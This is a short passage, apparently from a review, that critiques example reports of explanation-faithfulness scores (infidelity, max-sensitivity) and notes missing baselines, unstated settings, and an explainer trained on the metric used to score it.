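They recommend Quantus for computing the scores and give two short examples of a complete report. One, for a credit-risk model, gives an infidelity of 0.012 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other, for an image classifier, gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 within a radius of 0.02.

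Even these examples leave out information readers need. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the credit explanation's predictions are typically wrong by about 11 percentage points of default probability. If the noise typically changes the output by that much, an attribution of all zeros would do equally well. Comparing 0.012 with the infidelity of all-zero or random attributions would show whether it is good. The example also gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 without the number of neighbours or the normalisation, either of which could change the result substantially.

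The checklist also has no item on whether an explainer was trained or tuned on the metric later used to score it. A reader who sees only the scores, 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, would not know that Ra-NEM was trained on that measure.
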